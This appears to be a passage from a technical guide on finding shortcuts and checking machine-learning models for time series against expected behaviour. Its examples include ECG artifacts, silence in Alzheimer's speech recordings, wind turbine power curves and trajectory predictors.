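The simplest explanation for a region of high error is that its data are hard for every model. In *QuitoBench* (2026), the average error was 0.205 on series with a strong trend, strong seasonality and little noise, and 0.749 on noisy series with a trend but little seasonality. *It's TIME* (2026) found that models differ less in accuracy when a series has high spectral entropy, meaning its variation is spread over many frequencies instead of a few clear cycles. To separate hard data from a weak model, the analyst can fit the tree to the difference between the model's error and that of a simple forecast. If the region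 no longer stands out, a better model may not help much there, but users should still be careful with that region.

Another possibility is that the property in the rule merely accompanies the real cause. Kjærnli, Mas-Ribas and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Robustness of Time-series Forecasting Models with CounterfacTS*, offer a tool for testing this. It splits a series into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder, lets the user change one of them, and shows the new forecast and its error. Seasonal strength, for example, is

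$$R_S^2=1-\frac{\sigma^2(R)}{\sigma^2(R+S)}$$

where $S$ is the seasonal part, $R$ is the remainder and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. If $S$ has a variance of 3, $R$ has a variance of 1 and the two are unrelated, the strength is 0.75. Halving the seasonal swings lowers it to 0.43. If a rule blames weak seasonality and the error rises after this change, the property probably does affect the forecast. If the error stays the same, the rule may have picked up something else that weakly seasonal series have in common. The tool recalculates all the properties after each change, because altering one can shift the others.

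This test suits forecasting, where the altered series includes its own future values to compare with the forecast. It doesn't apply directly to the mortality model. An analyst can raise a patient's recorded mobility score and see whether the prediction changes, but nobody knows whether a more mobile version of that patient would have survived. It is more practical to compute error attributions for patients in the risk region and for similar patients outside it. The inputs whose contributions differ most between the two groups are the first to examine as possible causes.

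## Finding shortcuts in the training data

An input that stands out in a risk region may be a shortcut that stops working once the model is in use. Shortcuts are hard to notice because they usually raise test accuracy. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to pick up a shortcut when it is easier to learn, or less noisy, than the evidence that matters.

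### How shortcuts enter a time series

Recording equipment can reveal the label when the patients and the healthy people come from different places. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to detect a parasitic infection from heart traces. One training source contained only infected Brazilian patients. Another contained only Europeans, whom the organisers assumed to be free of the disease, and its traces had 500 readings per second instead of 400. A model that recognised the European recordings could therefore rule out the disease without examining the heartbeat. The median score fell from 0.279 on one hidden source to 0.236 and 0.100 on two others. This drop is consistent with a shortcut but doesn't prove one, because the source with the lowest score also had more patients without symptoms.

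Padding is filler that developers add to short recordings so that all have the same length. In *MUPA2E*, Gkikas, Nichols and colleagues (2026) trained a model to tell positive from negative emotions using video of the face and EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They padded short recordings with zeros, then noticed that 62% of the positive recordings lasted 30 seconds, compared with 25% of the negative ones. A rule that used only duration was 68.6% accurate, close to the model's 70.1%. When they cut every recording to 20 seconds and retrained the model, its accuracy fell to 62.7%. Cutting also discards real signal, so padding may not account for the whole drop.

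Silent parts of a recording can contain background noise from the room, as in the Alzheimer's study below. In factories, operating speed can be a proxy for the forces that determine quality, as in the sheet-metal example.

Treatment that has already begun is another kind of shortcut. *bioLeak* (2026) warns about predicting a diagnosis from medications, procedures and billing codes that follow from it. For example, an order for antibiotics may show that a doctor already suspects sepsis. A model that relies on the order can look very accurate but raise its alarm too late to help. Testing the model at a second hospital may not expose the problem, because doctors there also order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis.

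Leakage from the future occurs when training data contain information that would not exist yet at the time of the forecast. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes a common cause, which is cutting a series into overlapping windows before dividing it into training and test data. Suppose a model forecasts the next reading from the previous 20, with windows one step apart, and a random 80% of the windows go into training. The true value for any test forecast is also an input in the next 20 windows, and about 16 of those will be in the training set. Developers can prevent this by dividing the series at a date, leaving a gap between the two parts, and then cutting the windows.

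### Why a random split does not expose them

A random split gives the test set the same shortcuts as the training set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) points out that accuracy then stays high throughout model selection and evaluation.

In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) planted a recording artifact in 98% of the heart traces from patients with a heart attack and in 2% of the others. A rule based only on the artifact would be 98% accurate on a random test set, but 50% accurate at a simulated second hospital where half of all traces had the artifact regardless of diagnosis. The networks they trained relied on this shortcut. Their AUROC for heart attacks was only 0.67 to 0.69 at the second hospital, and the artifact alone could flip between 75% and 91% of their heart-attack predictions.

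Random splits also let a model recognise individual cases. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) examines a dataset in which ten people each saw 72 images 72 times while researchers recorded their EEG. Later studies trained models to predict from the EEG the category of object a person was looking at. Because their splits put responses to every image in both the training and test data, a model could recognise the image and recall its category. Models could even "decode" made-up categories. With the confound removed, all the gains that six later papers had reported over the original study appeared to disappear.

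*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), on detecting faults in bearings, recommends putting all measurements from one bearing, or all records from one patient, on the same side of the train-test split. This stops a model from recognising individual bearings or patients in the test data, but it doesn't help if the shortcut is present throughout the dataset. Exposing such a shortcut requires data from another source or a test that removes it.

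### From class averages to a removal test

An analyst who suspects a shortcut can work in four steps.

1. Compute attributions for the training data and average them separately for each class. A habit that affects a whole class is easier to see in the average than in single maps.
2. Look for high scores where no cause can lie, such as padding, the first reading, the seconds before a patient speaks or the frequency of the mains supply. It is best to list these places before looking at the maps, since almost any pattern can seem reasonable afterwards.
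3. Remove the suspect part, or swap it between recordings from different classes, and check whether the prediction follows it. A swap keeps the input more realistic than a deletion does.
4. Test the model on data in which the pattern is absent or unrelated to the label.

The search for risk regions needs held-out data, but the first step uses training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows why with an image classifier that had learned to recognise sheep by a small patch added to the training pictures. When the classifier mislabelled a test picture that lacked the patch, a heatmap of that picture could not show the patch as the cause.

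Removing part of a trained model's input shows whether the model uses that part. Training a new model on that part alone shows only whether it contains information about the label, not whether the original model uses that information.

### The Shortcut Aggregate Gradient score

Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, turn the first two steps into a single number. For each time step $t$ and class $c$, they average the gradient of the model's training loss $L$ over the $n_c$ series in that class and take the absolute value:

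$$\delta_{t,c}=\left|\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,t}}\right|$$

The score is the largest of these values as a share of their total:

$$\mathrm{SAG}(c)=\frac{\max_t \delta_{t,c}}{\sum_t \delta_{t,c}}$$

The method reports a shortcut if any class scores above a threshold $\epsilon$, set at 0.15. Suppose a series has 101 time steps, 100 of them with an average gradient of 0.01 and one with 0.25. The score is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, so the method reports a shortcut. Because the average keeps the signs, gradients that have opposite signs in different series cancel, while a reading that always affects the loss in the same way stands out.

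To test the score, researchers added a spike to the first reading of every training series in one class and left the other class and the test data unchanged. On GunPoint, a dataset that includes arm movements of an actor drawing a gun, this cut a network's test accuracy from 90% to 49%. The likely reason is that the network assigned nearly all the test series to the other class because none of them had the spike.

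They repeated this on 40 two-class datasets. The spike clearly raised the model's test loss in 24 of them, and the score correctly identified the class with the planted spike in 19 of those 24. The table shows six of the 24.

| Dataset | Time steps | Planted class, before | Planted class, after | Untouched class, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint | 150 | 0.036 | 0.218 | 0.047 |
| WormsTwoClass | 900 | 0.009 | 0.300 | 0.050 |
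| ItalyPowerDemand | 24 | 0.099 | 0.251 | 0.153 |
| SharePriceIncrease | 60 | 0.056 | 0.199 | 0.257 |
| Coffee | 286 | 0.031 | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| DodgerLoopWeekend | 288 | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.028 |

#### How far the result carries

Finding the planted class in 19 of only 24 datasets is compatible with a true detection rate of about 58% to 93%. The threshold also looks closely fitted to these datasets. Without a spike, no class scored above 0.15, but one class in ItalyPowerDemand reached 0.146. A threshold of 0.10 would have found the planted class in 22 datasets instead of 19, but it would also have raised false alarms on two unmodified datasets. Ibarra and colleagues did not test either threshold on new data.

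A fixed threshold also triggers alarms more easily for short series than for long ones. If every reading had the same average gradient, the score would be one divided by the number of time steps. A score of 0.15 is 3.6 times that value in ItalyPowerDemand and 135 times that value in WormsTwoClass.

In four of the 24 datasets, the untouched class also scored above 0.15, and in SharePriceIncrease it scored higher than the planted class. These high scores may not be entirely wrong, because a two-class model that treats a spike as evidence for one class treats its absence as evidence for the other, so the first reading matters to both. But in SharePriceIncrease, an analyst who examined only the highest-scoring class would have looked at the wrong series.

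The evaluation left out the 16 datasets in which the spike did no clear harm. If the score is also high on those datasets, it detects harmless spikes too, and the analyst will spend time on them. If it is low, the score is more useful than the published figures suggest.

The planted spike was also easy to find, because it sat at the same reading in every series of one class and in none of the other. Anyone could have spotted it without a model by checking how well each reading alone separates the classes. The study doesn't compare the score with this check. It also tested only one type of network and no naturally occurring shortcuts.

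### Shortcuts that the score could miss

The score works best when the whole shortcut is in one reading. If the shortcut covers seven consecutive readings with equal gradients, each has at most a seventh of the total, or 0.143, which is below the threshold. The zeros that pad a short recording usually cover far more than seven readings. A spike that appears at a different time in each series also lowers the score, because averaging spreads its gradients over many positions.

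Shortcuts at a particular frequency are even harder to find. Varam and colleagues planted three artifacts in separate networks: mains hum, a calibration pulse at the start of the trace, and a filter that removed detail above about 20 Hz. The score might reveal the pulse if the network relied on its edge. Hum is present throughout the recording, and if it starts at a different point of its cycle in each trace, the signed gradients will tend to cancel out. The filter leaves no mark at any particular moment. *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical images, raises a similar concern that explanations of single images may miss noise that a particular scanner adds across the whole image.

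A model can also learn a shortcut from which values are missing. Doctors order some tests only when they are worried, so the presence of a lab result can predict the diagnosis, whatever the result is. A gradient doesn't capture this effect because it only measures how the prediction responds to a change in the value.

An analyst can cover some of these cases by scoring frequencies instead of time steps, as in the spoken-digit test, and by adding an input that marks which values are missing. Simple rules based on duration, sampling rate or the number of tests are also worth trying, since the duration rule for the emotion data needed no attribution.

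Researchers can also have a language model examine the network. Varam and colleagues gave three language models the network's weights, heart traces from the second hospital and 30 runs of the network. Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 identified all three artifacts, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash missed the filter. None reported an artifact in a control case without one. However, Varam and colleagues told the models in the prompt that the network did worse at the second hospital and that relying on anything other than the heart was a defect, and they gave each model only one attempt per case.

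### Silence in recordings of Alzheimer's patients

The Pitt corpus is a widely used collection of recordings in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, became suspicious because models did much better on the original recordings than on versions from which others had removed the noise. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.)

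They trained wav2vec 2.0, a speech network, on whole recordings, on the participant's speech alone and on the silent stretches alone. No participant was in both the training and the test data. They did this again with Mandarin recordings of the same task, then repeated everything after reducing steady background noise and evening out the volume. The table shows the accuracy in percent.

| Input | Pitt, original | Pitt, cleaned | Mandarin, original | Mandarin, cleaned |
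|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| Participant's speech | 90.3 | 77.4 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Silence | 98.9 | 63.1 | 57.3 | 58.8 |

Silence alone gave the best result on the original Pitt recordings, with about three errors in 260. The researchers conclude that the network used background noise and other traces of the recording environment. People with Alzheimer's may pause more, which could also make silence informative, but the researchers joined the silent stretches together and used only the first 35 seconds, which removes most information about the length of the pauses. They do not establish why the noise and other traces differed between patients and healthy people.

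The 63.1% accuracy on cleaned silence may be no better than answering "Alzheimer's" every time. The original set had 168 patients and 99 healthy participants, so that answer would be right 63% of the time if the silent recordings had the same mix.

If a network does well on silence, the shortcut exists, but a network trained on speech may not use it. To test whether it does, Liu and colleagues trained a network only on participants' speech and then gave it only the interviewer's speech from each recording. It identified the participant's diagnosis in 83.1% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin data. The interviewer did not have the disease, so the network must have used something else the two voices had in common, most likely the sound of the room or the equipment. Interviewers may also speak differently to patients, but the lower Mandarin result suggests that this has a smaller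 effect.

Removal and swap tests exposed this shortcut without any attribution. A heatmap might have highlighted the silent stretches, but because the noise was also present while people spoke, the heatmap could equally have highlighted the speech and looked plausible.

The cleaning seems to have worked without destroying useful information, since it barely changed the results on the Mandarin recordings. The public "denoised" version of the corpus is harder to judge because, according to *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (2026), nobody has released the method used to produce it.

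#### Other speech datasets

In *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), Jouaiti and Ma ran similar tests on five other clinical speech datasets and found that models using only silence often did as well as models using the full recordings. Some of these results are weak evidence of a shortcut. For depression, with one set of features, both silence and full recordings gave an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.74. But labelling everyone as not depressed would give about 0.66, so the model may have learned little from either. For the speech disorder dysarthria, silence gave 0.90 and full recordings 0.87, but the dataset has only 15 speakers, with about three in the test set.

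Attribution did help identify a possible shortcut in the dysarthria model. Shapley values ranked loudness highest, which may reflect the distance to the microphone. After Jouaiti and Ma evened out the volume, the model scored 0.83, about the same as before, and relied on other features. Loudness was therefore not essential, but the features that replaced it could be real signs of dysarthria or another shortcut.

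### Eye movements in brain recordings

Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, used attributions to find a probable shortcut in EEG recordings. Their models classified whether a person was closing, or imagining closing, the left or the right fist. A target appeared on the left or right of a screen, so people may have moved their eyes towards it.

They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network to the inputs, and added up the scores for each electrode over all recordings. They first checked the method on a model that detects heartbeats in EEG, where it correctly highlighted the electrode nearest the heart. They also removed electrodes from one fist model in order of importance. Ordering them by the summed scores had 7.6 times the effect of a random order, while using a separate order for each recording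 had 15.5 times the effect. Combining the recordings therefore made the pattern easier to see but lost a good deal of detail.

Models that did little better than chance on new people relied heavily on electrodes near the eyes. The researchers suggest that these models learned to use eye movements as a shortcut. But the new people saw the same targets, so that shortcut should have worked on them too. Overfitting to noise in those electrodes seems more likely.

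The successful models are the better example. They relied on electrodes at the sides of the head, which are closer to brain areas that control the eyes and face than to those that control the hands. To test this, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues trained 20 new models on each of three sets of electrodes. Average accuracy was 66.4% with all the electrodes, 58.4% without ten suspect ones and 63.5% with only those ten, so the ten alone were nearly as good as the full set. Results varied widely between runs, and the study did not remove ten other electrodes for comparison.

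The test shows that these electrodes matter, but not that the signal comes from eye movements. *Mixed Signals* offers some support for that explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the weights of a network for the same left-or-right task, using eye movement towards the target as one of three cues, and the network was 76.9% accurate on 65 new people. A more direct test would be to put the target in the centre of the screen. If accuracy then fell to chance, the model would be of little use to a paralysed person who wants to move a prosthetic hand without looking at a target.

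## Comparing what a model uses with what should matter

An analyst looking for shortcuts looks for high attributions on parts of the input that cannot contain a cause of the outcome. For many machines, engineers also know which inputs should matter, in which direction and under what conditions, and they can check a model against that knowledge in four steps.

1. Before computing any attributions, write down which inputs should matter, whether a higher value should raise or lower the output, and when the effect should disappear. List inputs that cannot matter as well.
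2. Turn these expectations into something to compare with, such as a formula from physics or a set of cases in which an input has a known effect.
3. Compute the model's attributions, and those of the formula if there is one, with the same data and the same reference input.
4. Measure the disagreement, for example with the correlation between the two sets of attributions or the share of cases in which an input has the wrong sign.

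As in the search for shortcuts, analysts should list what they expect to matter before they look at the attributions. Southam, Fan and Li (2026), in *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP*, explained a network that forecasts wind power for the next 24 hours at sites in four American states. The dominant input was the site's identity number, which they put down to terrain and local climate. Most inputs gained importance at around 6 am and 9 pm, which they linked to sunrise and sunset. They may be right, but they could have linked a peak at noon to the heat of the sun just as easily. Heavy reliance on the site number could also mean that the network has memorised each site's usual output, which would not help at a new site. An expectation set in advance, such as "the latest measured output should matter for the first few hours and then fade", is a real test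 because the attributions can contradict it. This network would have passed, since the latest output was useful for about seven hours.

### What physics predicts for a wind turbine

A power curve model estimates a turbine's output from the weather. Operators use such models to predict how much electricity a turbine will produce and to notice when it produces less than it should. The underlying formula is

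$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,A\,v^3\,c_p$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $A$ is the area that the blades sweep, $v$ is the wind speed and $c_p$ is the share of the wind's power that the rotor extracts.

Wind speed should matter most, because doubling it multiplies the power in the wind by eight. Air that is 5% denser should raise the output by 5%, but only up to the rated wind speed, at which the generator reaches its maximum output. Above that speed, the turbine turns its blades to hold the output constant, so density should hardly matter.

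Turbulence is the standard deviation of the wind speed over ten minutes divided by the mean speed. It should raise a turbine's output in light winds and lower it near the rated speed. If the wind alternates between 5 and 7 metres per second, the average of $v^3$ is 234, compared with 216 for a steady wind of 6, so the turbine produces about 8% more. If the wind alternates between 10 and 14 and the rated speed is 12, the gusts add nothing, but the lulls cut the output by 42%, so the turbine produces about 21% less than in a steady wind of 12.

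In *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve*, Letzgus and Müller (2023) tested whether models learn these relationships from data. They used two years of public records from four 2-megawatt turbines at one site. Removing incomplete records and periods when a turbine was stopped or throttled left about 50,000 ten-minute averages per turbine. They trained the models on one year and tested them on the other, using only wind speed, air density and turbulence as inputs.

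The physics-based comparison model starts from the manufacturer's power curve and corrects it for air density and turbulence, following an international standard. It needs no fitting to a turbine's own data. It was compared with five learned models: two that fit simple formulas to separate ranges of wind speed, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a small neural network with six neurons and a large one with 250. On the test year, the physics-based model had an average error of 43.8 kilowatts. The learned models' average errors ranged from 33.6 kilowatts, for the large network, to 36.6 kilowatts.

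### The agreement score

With three inputs there are only eight combinations, so the Shapley values can be exact. As the reference input, Letzgus and Müller took the lowest value of each input in the training data. This is close to no wind, so the attributions account for nearly the whole output. For each input, they then correlated the learned model's attributions with those of the physics model and combined the three results:

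$$R^2_{\text{phys}} = 0.8\,R^2_{v} + 0.15\,R^2_{\rho} + 0.05\,R^2_{\text{TI}}$$

Here $R^2_v$, $R^2_\rho$ and $R^2_{\text{TI}}$ are the correlations for wind speed, density and turbulence, and a score of 1 means full agreement. Correlation compares the shape of two effects but ignores their size, so a model that gave density twice the physical effect could still score 1. Letzgus and Müller wanted this because they did not trust the effect sizes from their simple physics model.

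The scores are easy to misread because every type of model trained on a full year had an average correlation of 1.00 for wind speed, which alone adds 0.8 to the score. A score of 0.90 therefore means that the model got only half of the remaining 0.2. The full-year models scored from 0.87 to 0.98, and Letzgus and Müller describe the one with the lowest score as failing in most aspects. With equal weights for the three inputs, the range is 0.49 to 0.92, which better shows how much the models differed.

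Some of these differences came from chance. On one turbine, ten small networks that differed only in their random starting weights had equal-weight scores between 0.49 and 0.87. A score, like other findings from attributions, therefore applies only to the network the engineer tested.

### Choosing a model from a few weeks of data

A new turbine does not yet have a year of data to train on. To imitate this, Letzgus and Müller trained models on periods from two weeks to twelve months and tested them all on the full test year. They kept only the models that beat the physics model on validation data, a random fifth of the training period. Of these, only the models trained on six months or more consistently beat the physics model over the full year.

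For models trained on up to three months of data, validation error correlated only weakly with error over the year (0.26). The agreement score correlated more strongly with yearly error (−0.63), and models that agreed more with physics tended to make smaller errors. If both relationships are roughly linear, validation error accounts for about 7% of the variation in yearly error and the agreement score for about 40%.

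A plausible reason is that two weeks in January contain mostly cold, dense air, and the validation readings come from the same two weeks. A model that has learned the wrong effect of density may therefore show no extra error until summer. The physics model includes the effect of density in every season, so comparing the two models can expose the mistake in January.

The evidence has some gaps. Models trained for longer tended to agree more with physics and make smaller errors, so part of the −0.63 correlation may come from mixing training periods of different lengths. The pattern did hold among models with similar validation errors, but a separate correlation for each training length would be more convincing. All four turbines were also at the same site.

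The weather that the attributions cover also matters. *XAI for Transparent Wind Turbine Power Curve Models* (Letzgus, 2022), an earlier version of the work, computed the explanations on the test year. If the later study did the same, its agreement score drew on a full year of weather, which the validation error did not. The operator of a new turbine would need nearby weather records or synthetic inputs that cover all seasons. With such inputs, the operator could also skip the attributions and measure how far the model's predictions are from those of the physics model. Letzgus and Müller compared their score only with validation error, so it is unclear how much the attributions add to this simpler check.

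### Raising the score

On turbine A, the large network with the lowest error (34.36 kilowatts) had an agreement score of only 0.898. Letzgus and Müller tried three ways of regularising this type of network, which means restricting what it can learn. They increased the penalty on large weights, removed training readings on which the physics model was far off, or trained the network to predict only the difference between the physics model and the measured output. All three raised the score, to as much as 0.965, and some of the resulting models had errors of about 35 kilowatts, an increase of less than 2%. If wind speed still contributes its full 0.8 to the score, the rest of the score rose from about half of the possible 0.2 to more than four fifths of it.

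Two of these methods almost guarantee a higher score, because one removes the data that contradict the physics model and the other builds the physics model into the prediction. A stronger weight penalty improved agreement on density but worsened it on turbulence, and the total score rose partly because density counts three times as much as turbulence. Letzgus and Müller measured the regularised models' errors only after training on a full year. The case for accepting a slightly higher error therefore depends on the earlier result for short training periods, and nobody has shown that deliberately raising a model's score has the same benefit as the score already being high. Letzgus and Müller advise using the score to reject models that clearly violate physics, without trying to maximise it.

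### Why a model may be right to disagree

The physics model is a simplification, so a more accurate model must differ from it somewhere. The large network's results suggest that this happened on turbine A. Errors are in kilowatts.

| Turbine | Error of physics model | Error of large network | Agreement on density | Agreement on turbulence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53.5 | 34.5 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| B | 37.2 | 32.7 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
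| C | 42.3 | 31.8 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| D | 42.1 | 35.5 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

The same type of network agreed well with the physics model on turbine B but poorly on turbine A, where the physics model had by far its largest error. The standard formula may be wrong for turbine A, perhaps because of the turbine's position or a badly calibrated sensor.

The turbulence correction is especially doubtful. The standard's rules were written for isolated turbines, but most turbines in a wind farm stand in the disturbed air behind others. Vratsinis, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of inflow conditions and turbine placement on the performance of offshore*, studied 13 months of data from more than 40 large turbines in the North Sea. When the wind speed upwind of the farm changed more strongly with height, front-row turbines tended to produce less than expected, while those in the middle and rear rows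 tended to produce more. Turbulence also had a different effect in disturbed air, particularly at low wind speeds. A model for a rear-row turbine could therefore be correct and still score badly against the standard formula. These turbines are much larger than the four in the earlier study, so the size of the effect may differ.

Engineers can often use measurements to find out which model is right. For turbine A, an engineer could take test readings with nearly the same wind speed, sort them by air density and plot the measured output next to both predictions. If the measured output rises with density but the network's prediction does not, the network is wrong. If the measured output matches the network's prediction instead, the formula needs correcting. In *Integrating Physics and Data-Driven Approaches* (2025), for example, attributions for a learned correction showed that a physical turbine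 model needed adjusting at wind speeds both above and below the mean.

### Finding out why a turbine underperforms

Attributions can also help diagnose the turbine itself, provided that the reference input is right. A turbine loses power when its rotor does not face the wind directly (yaw misalignment). Letzgus and Müller added random misalignments of up to 15 degrees to their data and multiplied the recorded output by $\cos^3$ of the angle, which is a loss of about 10% at 15 degrees. They trained a small network with the misalignment as a fourth input and checked whether the Shapley values for that input matched the known loss.

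The Shapley values were clearly wrong when the reference was all zeros or the average of all inputs. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a turbine would produce 1,000 kilowatts if it faced the wind and loses 100 because it is 15 degrees out of line. The zero reference contains no wind, so in half of the orders in which the calculation adds the inputs, the misalignment comes before the wind and contributes 0 because there is no output to lose. It contributes −100 in the other half, so its average is −50, only half of the real loss. The average reference already contains some misalignment. If the angles are spread evenly between 0 and 15 degrees, a turbine at the average of 7.5 degrees gets a misalignment contribution of zero, although it loses about 2.5% of its output.

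Letzgus and Müller got much closer to the true loss with a reference that combined zero misalignment, the healthy state, with typical weather for the measured wind speed. They used this reference to compare two readings at the same wind speed. The turbine produced about 40 kilowatts more than the model's standard curve in February and about 100 kilowatts less in September. An operator who looked only at output would have inspected the turbine in September. The attributions traced the September shortfall to the weather and showed that favourable weather in February had hidden a significant misalignment.

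In this test, the operator could have read the misalignment directly from the input. The method would be more useful for causes that are harder to monitor, such as blade angle or the influence of neighbouring turbines. It can only identify effects that the model has learned correctly, so the comparison with physics should come before the diagnosis.

### Do path predictors use the people around them?

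People avoid each other, and drivers brake for whoever is in front of them, so a model that predicts the paths of pedestrians, cyclists and cars should use the positions and movements of others nearby. There is no formula for these paths like the one for wind power. Developers of several well-known predictors credited part of their accuracy to the ability to use information about others nearby. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) tested this claim for three of them: Trajectron++, PECNet and Social-STGCNN.

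They computed Shapley values of the prediction error, with the sign chosen so that a positive value means the input improved the prediction. The reference for the person's own past path is somebody standing still, and the reference for a neighbour is the same scene without that neighbour. Replacing the neighbour's path with an average one would have left a person in the scene who might still influence the prediction. Most of these models represent a scene as a network of links between people, so removing a neighbour only requires cutting a link.

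Suppose a pedestrian is about to step aside for a cyclist. The model's prediction is off by 5 metres with neither the pedestrian's past path nor the cyclist as input, 2 metres with only the past path, 4.8 metres with only the cyclist and 1 metre with both. Adding the past path first reduces the error by 3 metres and adding it second reduces it by 3.8, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.4. Adding the cyclist reduces the error by 0.2 metres if it is added first and by 1 metre if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.6.

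To summarise a dataset, Makansi and colleagues take the most helpful neighbour in each case and average over all cases:

$$\phi_{\text{social}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{j}\ \phi(x_j)\Bigr]$$

where $\phi(x_j)$ is the Shapley value of neighbour $j$. They call this the social interaction score. If ten other people were in the scene and had no effect, the average over all neighbours would be only about 0.05, but the maximum is still 0.6. The maximum also prevents helpful and harmful neighbours from cancelling out. However, it says nothing about the harm, and the best of many small random effects tends to be above zero.

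A second test guards against reading too much into small positive scores. Makansi and colleagues added a random neighbour, taken from another scene or time, who cannot have influenced the person's path. In a good model, this neighbour's contribution should be near zero, and real neighbours should contribute more.

#### Streets and basketball

Three of the datasets show pedestrians, a university campus and city driving, and the fourth records the positions of ten basketball players and the ball. On the first three, the predictions relied almost entirely on the past path. The social interaction score was close to zero, and real neighbours contributed about as little as random ones. On the basketball data, real players contributed much more than random ones.

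Removing all the neighbours gave the same result. The table shows the average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted and true positions for the best of several predicted paths. Errors are comparable only within a row. For the variant, Makansi and colleagues gave Trajectron++ a deeper network for past paths and a separate link for each neighbour.

| Dataset | Trajectron++ | Without neighbours | Variant | Without neighbours |
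|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians (ETH-UCY) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Campus (SDD) | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| City driving (nuScenes) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Basketball (SportVU) | 4.86 | 6.62 | 4.78 | 7.49 |

In the city driving results, the variant nearly halved the error, but its error was just as low without any neighbours. The improvement must therefore have come from something other than better modelling of interactions. A developer who saw only the benchmark results might well conclude otherwise, because the variant has a separate link for each neighbour.

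The rise from 4.86 to 6.62 on the basketball data may overstate what the other players contribute, because the model's training data had no scenes with only one player. Makansi and colleagues addressed this for the variant by replacing players with ones from other games instead of removing them, and reached the same conclusions.

#### Why this matters for automated driving

An automated car plans its path around the predicted paths of other road users. Most of the time, they carry on as they were, so a predictor that only extends their past paths does well. But suppose a child steps onto a crossing in front of the car ahead. A predictor that ignores the child forecasts that the car ahead will keep going, and the automated car may brake too late. The prediction will improve once the car ahead starts to slow down, because its past path then includes its reaction to the child, but the automated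 car will already have lost some of its time to brake.

Such failures are too rare to show up clearly in the average error. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also warns that predictors that use only past paths are less robust in complex scenes.

### Few interactions in the data or a fault in the model?

A contribution near zero does not prove that a predictor is unable to use neighbours, because the street data may contain too few interactions to learn from or to affect the average. The basketball results support this explanation, since the same type of model did use other players when interactions were frequent. *Who Walks With You Matters* (2024) also found that neighbours contributed far more to its predictions in basketball than in pedestrian scenes. Makansi and colleagues conclude that the street datasets are poorly suited to testing whether models learn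 interactions.

But later work suggests that the older models also missed useful information about neighbours. *Snapshot* (2024) found that information about other road users improved predictions for pedestrians in city traffic, especially when the model selected those road users by collision risk instead of distance. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) repeated the Shapley analysis on newer driving models. On the Waymo dataset, the model MTR had an average displacement error of 0.700 with all neighbours and 0.893 with none. Even on nuScenes, where Trajectron++ had gained nothing from neighbours, two newer models had errors 6% and 7% lower with neighbours than without. Some of this gain may again arise because empty streets are unfamiliar to models trained on busy ones. Comparing each model with a second one trained without neighbours would be a fairer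 measure of the information in the data.

The newer models use neighbours, but not always well. One of the nuScenes models, QEANet, had an error of 1.116 with no neighbours, 1.053 with all of them and 0.961 with only those that had a helpful Shapley value. On this measure, the harmful neighbours undid more than half of the benefit of the helpful ones. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much the selected neighbours help, because Jost and colleagues chose them after seeing the true path. Even if every neighbour changed the prediction at random, keeping only those that happened to improve it would reduce the error.

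Their comparison of training runs is harder to dismiss. Within a single trained model, the same neighbours kept helping or harming when the researchers repeated the prediction with different random numbers. But across five models trained with different seeds, agreement on which neighbours helped was close to chance. If the models had learned how road users really influence each other, they should have agreed much more often.

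Jost and colleagues also used labels from an earlier project in which people marked the relevant road users in each scene. Relevant road users were only slightly more likely than others to improve MTR's predictions. Removing the irrelevant ones changed the error by an average of 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for another model, EDA, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, when it should have changed almost nothing. The labels are partly a matter of judgement, and a few "irrelevant" road users may have mattered, but changes of this size still point to a fault in the models. Adding a component that limits how much information passes from neighbours to the prediction only reduced the changes to 11.6% and 14.8%, and training runs still disagreed.

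### When disagreement does indicate a fault

The turbine formula and the labels for road users are both open to dispute. Chen, Zhan and colleagues avoided this problem in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) by training four neural networks on a simulation of a fluid heated from below. A companion program, called an adjoint, calculates how a small change in the simulation's starting state affects the temperature in a chosen region later. The networks should respond to such changes as the simulation does, because it produced all their training data.

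All four networks forecast the fluid well, with relative errors below about 12% even after 100 steps, but their sensitivities were very different. The most accurate network scored about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means a network's gradients form the same pattern as the adjoint's and 0 means the patterns are unrelated. The others scored about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, and the second most accurate network was one of the two at 0.3.

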